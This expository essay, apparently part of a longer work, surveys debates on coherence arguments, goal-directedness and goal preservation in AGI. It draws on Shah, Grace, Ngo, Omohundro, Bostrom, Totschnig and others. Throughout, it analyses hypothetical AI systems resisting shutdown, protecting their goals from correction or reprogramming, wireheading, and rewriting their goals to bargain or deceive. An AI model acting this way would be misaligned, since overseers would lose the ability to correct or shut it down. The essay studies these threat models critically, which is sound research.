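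The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule the robot out, because it puts no limit on how much utility each outcome can have. Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes form 45 pairs, so a complete list of an agent's choices between them has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. Adding lotteries creates infinitely many options, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, we can still describe its choices with ten numbers, the utilities of the ten outcomes.

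Most of the axioms concern how an agent handles chance, which has little to do with why people fear AGI. In a world without chance, where an AGI could predict everything exactly, the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. But the hospital AGI that shortened its waiting lists by turning patients away would be just as dangerous there, because the danger comes from which outcomes it ranks highest.

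Shah accepts that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe recognisable goals. He also thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he denies that the mathematics shows this.

### Whether a goal is the best explanation

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection. Although we learn nothing from the fact that some utility function fits a system, he argues that we do learn something if treating the system as a maximiser is the best way to predict it.

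You could predict the twitching robot with a computer program that prints "twitch" over and over. You could also use one that models the whole universe, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on Shah's utility function, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. By contrast, you could in principle predict a chess program by working through its code by hand, but in most situations you would do better to ask which move would win.

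Fernandez therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters the difference in length between the shortest program that treats the system as a maximiser and the shortest one that doesn't by at most a fixed amount.

He also has a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as a maximiser. Shah objects that many people's best model of their laptop is that it is trying to do something, and they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. So whether a system counts as goal-directed in this version depends partly on how much the observer knows about it.

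The shortest-program version avoids this problem but is hard to apply to an AGI. We would need to know how the AGI behaves in a wide range of situations, and if we knew that, we could check directly whether it deceives people or resists being switched off. Fernandez usefully explains what step 3 means. He thinks it is true because people will find most systems more intelligent than themselves easiest to predict by treating them as maximisers, but he defers the argument for this further claim.

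### Letting utility depend only on outcomes

Another response is that nobody had utility functions like Shah's in mind. The commuter with circular preferences paid £3 to get back the train ticket he started with. If utility can depend on the whole history, he might enjoy swapping tickets, and then nobody has exploited him. The money-pump argument depends on his being exploited, so it requires the assumption that he cares only about where he ends up.

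We could make this explicit by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at one time, with no record of the actions that led to it. The states before and after the commuter's swaps then differ only by the missing £3. Shah's construction no longer works as it stands, because it needs utility to depend on actions or histories.

But the theorem doesn't impose this restriction. It works equally well whether the outcomes are snapshots or histories. Someone who chooses snapshots assumes that the system cares about how the world turns out and not how it gets there, which is a large part of what step 3 was meant to establish.

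The assumption could still be true, and there is reason to expect it of many AI systems. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. If the score depends on results, going round in circles scores badly, so training is unlikely to produce a system that prefers to do it. Evolution presumably did something similar to animals. This is a much better argument than one that appeals only to rationality, but it gives us less reason to expect goals in a system whose training scores something other than results.

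Coherence can also give us testable predictions once we know what a particular system needs. If we assume that a bacterium searching for food needs energy, and that how it spends that energy matters to it only as a means to other things, we can predict that it won't keep swimming back and forth between two places without getting any better fed. This prediction could be false, so it is a substantive claim about bacteria. We have to supply the assumptions about energy ourselves, which is easy for a bacterium and much harder for an AGI that nobody has built yet.

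### Whether anyone can define coherent behaviour

Richard Ngo sees a more basic problem in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The theorem is about an agent's preferences at a single moment, most of which concern choices it will never face, while Yudkowsky's argument is about what we would observe an agent doing over time. To connect the two, we need a definition of coherence for observed behaviour, and Ngo tries two definitions.

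If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, no behaviour is ever incoherent, for Shah's reason. If they are snapshots, the definition has more force. Each state s has a utility u(s), and the agent must always choose as if it were maximising a total value V that satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = u(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is what that state is worth in itself, plus the expected value of the best course of action from there.

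Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, although she could have stayed put at any point. Let F, J and B be the three cities, and let c be what $50 is worth to her. If she is coherent, then:

- V(J) − c ≥ V(F)
- V(B) − c ≥ V(J)
- V(F) − c ≥ V(B)

Adding these up gives −3c ≥ 0, which is impossible if money is worth anything to her. So her choices do seem to count as inconsistent under this definition.

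However, she never returns to exactly the same state, because she is a little older and remembers the trip. If we call this new state F′, the last line becomes V(F′) − c ≥ V(B). The contradiction disappears, because we can set V(F′) as far above V(F) as we like. So on a strict reading, the definition doesn't rule out any series of choices either.

We would normally ignore the sunburn. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say she changed her mind or never had a settled preference. We don't treat the memory of refusing as part of what she is buying. But no theorem requires an AGI to ignore the details we ignore. We have to decide which differences between states matter, and we naturally choose the ones that matter to people.

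Restricting utility to states also excludes some sensible goals. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment might not show whether she has succeeded, since the records for any year could be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and wouldn't be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly care about how things happen as well as how they end up.

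Like the money pumps, the travel example assumes that the agent's utility function stays the same. Ngo is willing to accept that a sufficiently capable AGI would rarely change its utility function, but he treats this as a separate claim.

He concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. His examples still show that calling an agent's behaviour incoherent requires assumptions about what the agent could reasonably care about.

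### Systems that improve themselves

The oldest version of the argument about AI avoids much of this problem because it assumes a goal from the start. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to act like the rational agents of economic theory. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

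*AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that when a system changes its own software, the change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence, while a careless change could make it work against its present goal for just as long. The system therefore has a strong reason to understand itself and be clear about what it wants before it changes anything. If it wants to play both chess and checkers, for instance, it needs some way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides one.

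Omohundro then compares such a system with companies and animals, which in competition suffer only from the mistakes that a rival is currently exploiting. An AI that could inspect its own design could look for every weakness, including those that nobody had yet exploited. He says it would have an incentive to remove them all, provided that this didn't take too many resources. Taken to the limit, this would make it a perfectly rational economic agent.

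This way, a capable system could become coherent without first losing money to anyone. But full maximisation can take too much computation. And as Petersen's rule shows, a system searching for weaknesses needn't treat gaps in its preferences as weaknesses.

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. His argument is about what happens to a system that already has a goal, so it can't show that a capable system must have one.

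What the goal covers also matters. Omohundro predicts that a powerful chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, because a robot that is off wins no more games. Chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades without trying to stop anyone from closing the program. They don't quite contradict Omohundro, who was talking about systems that can model the effects of their actions on the world and modify themselves. An ordinary chess engine evaluates board positions, none of which represents being switched off. But these engines do show that a program can pursue a goal with superhuman skill and perfectly consistent choices without having any goal outside the game.

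### Coherence as a force

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, defends a more cautious version in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that an outside observer can make sense of any behaviour. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may just have wanted a few days in Paris. But she thinks people often take Shah's argument to show more than this. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make some kinds more likely.

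She mainly argues that coherence depends on a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Alex might want exactly that series of twitches, or it might have several conflicting desires and twitch because none outweighs the others. In the second case, if Alex can notice the conflict and do something about it, it will probably change, even though its behaviour was consistent with some utility function all along.

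A more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off in return for limiting its owner to evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered, which costs its owner an extra $52 a year. The program might have some strange preference that this sequence satisfies. But if it is only trying to get a good membership and keep more money, and weighs the two differently each time, then it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

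Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. A system might reform itself, its makers (or the process that selects it) might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. She works out only self-reform in detail and expects the others to be similar.

No one has yet shown that a system under this pressure would become more goal-directed rather than turn into something like Shah's robot. Grace thinks it would usually stay much as it was, with fewer internal conflicts. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on twelve than start wanting to ride dolphins. It will also waste less. A company that keeps rotating between three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its effort undoing its own work, and would get further with any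 one of them.

The gym program is a better example for her than the red balls. A creature that is content with any price in a range has a gap in its preferences, like the woman with the violin and the boat, and could keep that gap without losing anything. The gym program has a stronger reason to change because its choices form a cycle. It prefers the $7 membership to the $5 one and the $6 one to the $7 one, but it would presumably prefer the $5 one to the $6 one if offered both.

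Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Hundreds of thousands of years of human evolution and culture haven't stopped many people from making the well-known inconsistent choices in Allais's lotteries. She adds that computers have quickly learned other things that took people that long, so the human record may be a poor guide.

### The objections of Ngo and Shah

In the comments on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she hadn't said what it means for a real system to have preferences inside it. She came closest in a footnote, where she suggested that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's problem applies to it too.

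Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, for example that having more points is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but nobody can say how many health points a person has. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a theory of health points could be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but said that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would go badly wrong, because the concept explains nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks people make the same mistake when they reason about AGI design in terms of utilities.

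Grace's essay contains a partial answer. She describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but there is a real difference between the couples that will probably affect which car drives off. We can find that difference by asking the couples what they want, but it is much less clear which parts of an AI model correspond to the passengers. Ngo's objection therefore makes it hard to say exactly when the force applies, or to measure it, but it doesn't give us a reason to think that the gym program would go on wasting money.

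Shah objected instead that Grace had misunderstood which argument he was attacking. He agreed that coherence arguments apply to a system that cares about reasonably simple things, but denied that a system must care about anything just because it is very intelligent. His examples were expert systems, which apply large collections of rules, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3 cared about anything.

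Grace answered by distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some sort of drive towards something, at least some of the time, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. On her account, coherence arguments give a system with weak goals a reason to develop strong ones, but a separate argument is needed to show that it will have weak goals at all. Shah agreed, and said he considered the step from intelligence to weak goals the poorly supported one.

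The word "imply" caused some of the confusion. In ordinary speech it often means that one thing makes another more likely, but Shah meant strict logical implication. Rob Bensinger suggested "entail", and the title of Shah's essay now uses that word.

### What determines the pressure

Grace and Shah eventually agreed that the force probably doesn't act on a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strongly it acts on other systems. It might become substantial as soon as a system has any goal, or it might stay weak until the system is nearly a perfect maximiser.

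AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which Grace wrote after this exchange and Shah approved, lists rough conditions for the force to change a system without outside help. The system has to be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to be worth acting on. The system has to respond by becoming more consistent, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because it liked every trade. And it has to be able to change its own preferences.

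The gym program might fail any of these tests. It might not remember last week's membership when it considers this week's offer, or a few dollars might not be worth the effort. It could also adopt a simple rule, such as never changing the same subscription twice in a month. The rule would stop the losses from this kind of offer without making the program's preferences any more consistent, and the program would then have less reason to reform them.

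If an AI's makers modify it, the result depends on what they want. Grace gives the example of an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays. It is perfectly coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. But if its owner has just refused to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday the AI buys her one for $15, the two of them together have wasted money, and she has a reason to correct it. She would change it to match her own preferences, and if those were inconsistent, it could end up less coherent than before. A company that wanted its assistant to agree with whatever each customer said might not want it to be consistent at all.

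## Whether a self-directing system would keep its goals fixed

A coherent AGI could still change its goal, just as a pianist might take up beekeeping. Omohundro and Bostrom give a separate reason to expect an AGI's goal to last. Omohundro lists preserving its utility function as one of a system's basic drives. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and treats it as an instrumental goal that agents with almost any final goal would share.

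### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make paperclips, and it is considering switching to thumbtacks. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it switches. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that the machine needs some standard for comparing the two options, and since it hasn't switched yet, that standard is the number of paperclips. So it keeps its goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

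In the usual illustration, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows that he would kill if he took it. He might be content as a murderer, but that doesn't count in the pill's favour, because he is judging the choice by the values he has now.

Totschnig calls this the finality argument and gives a second version of it. In that version, an agent would have a reason to change its final goal only if the change served a higher goal, and by definition no goal ranks above the final one. People have found this both frightening and hopeful. If the argument is right, an AGI would never give up a bad goal, but engineers who managed to give it the goal of serving humanity could rely on it indefinitely.

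In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that rationality biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if those desires are picked at random. This bias doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its desires, but it supports Bostrom's conjecture that the tendency to preserve goals doesn't depend on which goal an agent has.

Some apparent changes of goal don't conflict with the argument. Miller and his co-authors imagine an AGI that wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. If it found a proof, it would behave quite differently, but its utility function would be the same. They treat wireheading similarly, where a system that keeps a running score of its progress discovers that it can simply alter the score. On their view, the system still has its original goal, but people were wrong about what that goal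 was. The system wanted a high score all along, and making progress was only a means to it.

### How a system would come to have a fixed goal

In the thought experiment where Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill, he already has a settled aversion to killing. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy* and an essay shortly before it, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but asks why a system would come to have one.

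He calls the arrangement that people usually assume a wrapper. It works as a loop:

1. The system takes in observations and updates its picture of the world.
2. It proposes plans and predicts where each would lead.
3. A utility function scores the predicted results.
4. The system carries out the plan with the highest score, and starts again.

Learning can improve the system's picture of the world and its plans, but it cannot change the utility function. The system's abilities work equally well for any goal, and the fixed goal determines how the system uses them.

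People don't seem to work like this. A woman may skillfully plan a wedding, a house move and a research project, reasoning from ends to means each time, without a single permanent goal that directs her from one to the next. Writers on AI often cite the rapid rise of humans over other apes as a model for what AGI might do, and nostalgebraist points out that humans managed it without a wrapper. He also says his question is whether an AGI's preferences are fixed, not whether they are consistent.

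He thinks human values change because they depend on beliefs. A parent may say she loves her child unconditionally. Then she hears of a machine that could turn the child's brain into Napoleon's, and has to consider whether she would love the result. Her earlier feeling didn't settle this, because she had never imagined the possibility. He argues that if our values are about the world, we have to be able to revise them as we learn more about it.

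Charlie Steiner replied in a comment on the essay that designers who want a changing goal can program the changes in, and that the result will still be equivalent to some fixed goal. This is true in the same sense that Shah's twitching robot maximises a utility function, because we can always write one large rule that covers every change a system will make. It is more useful to ask how the system would respond to an attempt to change that rule. For example, an assistant whose goal is to give its owner whatever she wants will cook different dinners as her tastes change, but it might still stop her from reprogramming it to serve her neighbour.

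A system whose goals can change could also be dangerous. Donald Hobson imagines an AI that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then switches to staples. Its goal can change, but no argument about human welfare will change it. He thinks only a tiny share of possible systems with changeable goals would revise them the way people do. Another reply to nostalgebraist was that a mind whose goals keep shifting would still seek money and power, since money and power help with most things it might want next.

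### Two selves with one set of resources

Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's research institute, replied that goals probably start out unstable and become more stable. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. If human-Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf-Alice keeps turning it off, both waste their effort, and each would do better if they could agree on something and stop.

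We can put numbers on this. Suppose each self controls 50 units of work, and each spends 10 of them undoing what the other has done:

| Arrangement | Human-Alice's projects | Werewolf-Alice's projects | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| They undo each other's work | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Binding compromise, even split | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Binding compromise, uneven split | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Human-Alice finds a cure that costs 15 | 85 | 0 | 15 |

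Both selves prefer either compromise to going on as they are. Bensinger suggests that they could make a compromise binding by modifying themselves into a single agent whose utility function combines theirs. The standard argument then applies to this agent, so it has a reason to keep the combined goal.

Human-Alice would like the cure even better, but werewolf-Alice has a reason to prevent it. Suppose they fight for permanent control, the fight uses up 15 of the 100 units, and human-Alice has a 60% chance of winning. She can then expect 0.6 × 85 = 51 units, slightly more than she would get from an even split. But if they divide the 100 units in proportion to their chances of winning, she gets 60, and the werewolf gets 40 instead of an expected 34. One reply to nostalgebraist makes the same point about two rival AIs, which would divide the universe this way instead of going to war over it.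 Either a victory or a deal would replace the two alternating goals with a single lasting one.

A system whose goals change over time can still want a stable goal. At each point it can see the benefit of stability, though it would prefer the goal it has then to be the one that lasts. This resembles Grace's force towards coherence, except that the conflict is between the system's goals at different times.

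However, the argument depends on what the selves know and care about. Human-Alice has to foresee that the werewolf is coming and what it will want. The deal also has to hold after the moon rises. If human-Alice spends her 50 units as they agreed, werewolf-Alice could break the agreement that night. If they rewrite themselves instead, whichever of them is awake has to do the rewriting and could leave out the other's goals. An AI that could inspect its own code might detect this kind of cheating more easily than a person.

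Both selves must also care enough about later turns. Suppose the merger takes human-Alice 30 units of work now and saves her 10 on each of her later turns. If she gives each turn half the weight of the one before, the savings are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 10, so she won't merge. At 90%, they are worth 90, so she will. She breaks even at 75%. A system trained to care mainly about its current task could therefore keep changing its goals indefinitely, even if it understood that this wasted effort.

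Different goals at different times don't always conflict, either. If Alice wanted company by day and quiet by night, neither self would have reason to undo what the other did. Some changes are also unexpected. The pianist couldn't have made a deal with her future self, because she didn't know she would come to love bees. She could still have tried to lock in her love of the piano, for Gandhi's reason, but she had no conflict with her future self to end.

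According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky also expects processes outside the system to make its goals more stable. For example, training might do this because a system that keeps the same goals usually achieves more than one that keeps changing them. Researchers have begun to measure how far the goals of existing AI agents drift.

### Systems that add new values

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is misleading to picture separate selves with separate goals. In his account, a system that learns has many values, each of which influences its choices only in some situations, and the mixture changes as the system encounters new situations. These values form because training strengthens whatever was useful at the time.

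A system may therefore face a situation in which its values give it little guidance, and it can then gain by adding a new one. Pope gives the example of a person who believes in not stealing, not killing and being kind, and now has to choose between charities that these values hardly distinguish. She considers adopting classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall, and finds it much more helpful.

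But utilitarianism also applies to situations that her older values already covered. It might imply that she should steal from a rich man to pay for vaccines. So she looks for such conflicts, and for each one she can revise the new value, restrict it to questions such as charity, or give it up. She might end up with a version in which she follows the general rules that would make people happiest if everyone followed them, because this leaves the rule against stealing mostly intact. Pope thinks moral philosophy is roughly this process, and that any system capable of learning values would tend to do something similar.

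This is consistent with the Gandhi example. The woman, like Gandhi, judges the new value by her present ones and adopts it only because it accords with them. But the standard argument assumes a goal that applies to everything. A paperclip maximiser never needs another value, because it can rank every possible outcome by the number of paperclips. Whether Pope is right therefore depends on whether AGIs will have utility functions that rank every outcome or a set of values with gaps. Petersen's proofs about incomplete preferences show that an agent can keep such gaps without being open to exploitation.

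Pope agrees with Bensinger more than this suggests. He says that if a system's values were represented by intelligent enough parts, those parts should agree on a joint policy that makes the system act as though it had a utility function. He expects the policy to look like a negotiated balance among many values, with none dominating the rest. They mainly disagree about whether the negotiation ever ends. If a system keeps meeting situations that its values don't cover, it will have to keep renegotiating the policy.

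Even so, engineers might build a wrapper on purpose. One commenter on nostalgebraist's essay sketched a program of a few lines that asks an oracle for the command that will produce the most paperclips, runs it, and repeats. Pope agreed that this would work if someone had an oracle that knew how to pursue any goal, but he doubts that training would produce one. He expects that a system that has learned to pursue many different goals would end up with many goals of its own, and that its makers couldn't easily replace them all with one they chose.

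Vladimir Nesov suggested that AGIs without fixed goals would eventually build machines that had them, because such machines would use the universe's resources far more efficiently. Alex Turner, a researcher who comments as TurnTrout, replied that he saw little evidence for this, and that as far as he knew nobody had observed a trained network with a single goal that was active in every situation. Nesov would also need to explain why an AGI whose values were still developing would hand control to a machine that could never take later developments into account, since it would have an obvious reason not to.

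### What a goal means as knowledge grows

Totschnig's *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) argues that even an AGI with a clear final goal might revise it as its understanding of the world developed. He first considers two objections to the finality argument and finds them inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change their deepest aims, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky can reply that human minds are muddled and never had a truly final goal. The second is that turning the universe into paperclips seems unintelligent, but they can reply that it seems so only to creatures like us.

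His main objection is that the finality argument treats an agent's goals as entirely separate from its beliefs, whereas an agent has to understand its goals in terms of its beliefs. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen (not the Petersen who proved the results on incomplete preferences). Suppose a superintelligent machine could make more paperclips by using up all the paper in the universe and everyone who might want to clip it. The machine would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip if nobody can ever clip anything with it. If it decides that it isn't, it has a reason to leave some people and some paper alone.

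Petersen thought engineers might avoid this by specifying the alloy, the shape and the size. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. For instance, the definition of a metre refers to light, a vacuum and a second, so the definition would be badly confused if physics turned out to be.

An example from the history of chemistry shows what this could be like. In the 1770s Joseph Priestley isolated a gas that he called dephlogisticated air, because he believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston and that this gas contained none. Suppose someone at the time had built a machine to fill sickrooms with dephlogisticated air. Once it learned that phlogiston doesn't exist, it might conclude that its task was impossible, or it might work out what its makers had been trying to describe and supply oxygen. Its instructions wouldn't settle which it should do.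 Totschnig compares this to the long argument over whether judges should read a constitution as its authors understood it.

A version of this problem arises at the design stage, because engineers must choose what a utility function takes as its input. Suppose a machine is meant to make paperclips. If the input is what its cameras show, paperclips count only while they are in view, and the machine may do best by staring at them. If the input is the machine's internal model of the world, the function depends on how that model represents paperclips, and further learning may reorganise it. A chess program avoids both difficulties because the board always has the same 64 squares. Designers of a machine that acts in the open world will probably have to let it learn its goal from examples, and later experience could then change what it has learned. The machine might still act consistently, but in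 pursuit of a garbled version of the goal.

A defender of the finality argument could answer that the goal stays the same in all these cases and only the machine's understanding of it changes. Totschnig anticipates this reply and says the difference doesn't matter in practice, because nobody can predict what the machine will end up doing. He is surely right that this limits how far people could control an AGI by choosing its goal carefully. But when the machine in the sickroom turns to oxygen, it is still trying to pursue its original goal after discovering a mistake, much as the standard argument would predict. It might still resist anyone who told it to look after something other than sickrooms.

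Totschnig makes a bolder argument, which he considers incontrovertible. A general AI would understand what goals are, so it would know that there is no reason to pursue a goal unless it serves some value. It would therefore adopt a goal that people gave it only if its own values supported that goal. What it would then choose depends on where values come from. It might find them in the objective world, in its own faculty of reason, in its evolution or in its own will, and Totschnig argues that in each case we should expect it to change its original goal.

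This argument is less convincing. If a goal gets its authority from a value, then the value is what the agent ultimately wants, and the same question arises about whether the value could change. Gandhi refuses the pill because of a value. The argument also assumes that an AI which understood justification would care whether its own goal was justified. A system could presumably explain every theory of ethics accurately and still use that knowledge only to predict what philosophers will write. Miller and his co-authors ask what you could say to a machine that was about to turn you into paperclips. You could point out any error in its arithmetic, but otherwise your only hope would be to show that sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

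Totschnig could reply that such a machine lacks general intelligence because it has missed something important about goals. But this would make concern for justification part of the definition of intelligence, and it would no longer follow that an AGI in the ordinary sense, which is defined by performance, would have that concern. He has shown that an AGI might revise its goal on reflection, which was his stated aim, but this doesn't support his further conclusion that people needn't fear a paperclip AI.

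### Changing a goal in order to be believed

An agent can also have a good reason to change its goal even when it judges the change only by its present goal. Omohundro himself listed three exceptions to his rule: the agent has a preference about the form of its own utility function, storing the function takes up a lot of resources, or other agents would treat the agent better if it changed its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* is mostly about the third.

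An AGI might do better by its current utility function if it replaced that function, because others may respond to the function as well as to the AGI's behaviour. Behaving differently while keeping the old function may therefore not be enough. In the most extreme case, a villain who can read the AGI's utility function threatens to destroy everything the AGI values unless it adopts a different one.

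More ordinary cases involve promises. Suppose an AGI wants Alice's help, which would raise its utility by 10 and lower hers by 1. In return, it promises her a reward that would raise her utility by 4 and lower its own by 4. Once she has helped, the AGI would do better to withhold the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AGI gets nothing. Now suppose the AGI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 20, and lets her inspect the result. She can see that it will give her the reward, so she helps. By its original utility function, the AGI gains 10 − 4 = 6 instead of nothing.

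A good reputation might achieve the same thing without any rewriting, but Miller and colleagues observe that the ability to rewrite goals makes reputation less reliable. An AGI that cheated Alice could repair the damage by making itself honest before its next deal, so it has less to fear from being caught. It also looks suspicious if everyone knows it could make itself honest and it doesn't.

Total honesty wouldn't always be best for an AGI. Suppose it is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. The AGI loses, say, 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. If the AGI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI's average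 loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. If everyone knows it can lie, nobody believes its announcements, and it loses 2 each time. An AGI would therefore want to change its goals selectively, and the best changes would depend on whom it expected to deal with.

A series of such changes can produce an outcome that is terrible by the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They expect war to leave them with 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks (in billions), and surrender to produce 50 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared utility function, war is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and surrender is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so they surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now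 hates paperclips, although it judged each change to be an improvement at the time.

The AGI could have included a clause in its first rewrite forbidding any later change that was worse by its original function. But its allies would want to know about any such clause, since one that made it easy to drop the thumbtacks later would make the alliance worth less. They would also worry that it had hidden a program to switch its old goal back on. After the rewrite, the AGI would share this worry and search its own code for anything its former self had left behind.

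The standard argument still holds, because the AGI judges each step by the goal it has at the time, but judging this way doesn't always keep the goal fixed. An AGI far more powerful than anyone else would have nobody to reassure and no reason to change its goal. One in fierce competition with its equals might, under certain conditions, trade away almost all of its original goal for whatever helped it survive. For that to happen, the AGIs would also have to be able to observe one another's goals at least partly, and to lack an easier way to make a promise binding. If the AGI could leave Alice's reward with someone they both trusted, it could keep its utility function unchanged.

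### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The standard argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to agents with any ends, so it can rely only on means-rationality. They argue that means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals.

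Southan defended the paper in an online discussion, using the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. Has she made a mistake? It depends on how she should have judged Tuesday's refusal on Monday:

| How Ronya judges Tuesday on Monday night | Failures if she keeps the goal | Failures if she abandons it |
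|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has on Monday | 0 | 1 |
| By that goal, but only while she still has it | 0 | 0 |

Abandoning the goal is a mistake if judged in the first way, but if judged in the second, she may keep it or abandon it as she likes. Southan and his co-authors defend something close to the second view. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is often rational, and denies only that giving it up is irrational.

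One critic answered with a case from the paper itself. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays half painted. The critic agrees that she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall. But the critic thinks she makes a mistake earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows she must press it to get one.

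The paper rejects this reply, arguing that abandoning a goal can't count as failing at it while the agent still has the goal. The failure can only come later, when the goal is no longer the agent's. But an agent can be irrational before it fails. If someone who wants to catch a flight on Friday throws away her passport on Wednesday, she is being irrational on Wednesday, although she won't miss the flight until Friday. Southan's side has to say that a goal differs from a passport because losing the goal also removes the reason to care. But Gandhi refuses the pill precisely because he expects it to remove his reason to care.

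Seth Herd, another participant in the discussion, thought the real disagreement was about what a goal is. If having a goal includes wanting it to come about, then an agent won't knowingly bring about a future in which the goal isn't achieved. Southan prefers to define a goal more broadly, as any end an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence might not care about things the way people do.

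For predicting what a machine will do, the word "rational" matters less than how the machine scores the future. Suppose V₀ is its present utility function, V_t is whatever function it will have at a later time t, and s_t is the state of the world then. A machine that maximises the expected value of

Σ V₀(s_t)

judges every future moment by its present goal, so it will generally protect that goal. One participant pointed to a paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues that reached this conclusion formally. A machine that maximises the expected value of

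Σ V_t(s_t)

judges each moment by whatever goal it will have at the time. It has no reason to protect its present goal, but it would behave in a way that nobody wants, because it would do best by giving itself a goal that was very easy to satisfy, such as that 1 should equal 1.

Southan says the paper's argument doesn't assume either formula and isn't a prediction about what AIs will do. A commenter suggested that AIs would probably preserve their goals anyway, because people roughly do, current AIs seem to, and nobody has a good plan for building useful AIs that don't. Southan called this plausible but narrower than Bostrom's claim, since it depends on future AIs resembling the minds we know. The commenter also said that people had tried to describe mathematically an AI that was indifferent to changes in its goals, and that none of the results so far was satisfactory.

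## Why an oracle might be safer, and how it could still steer events

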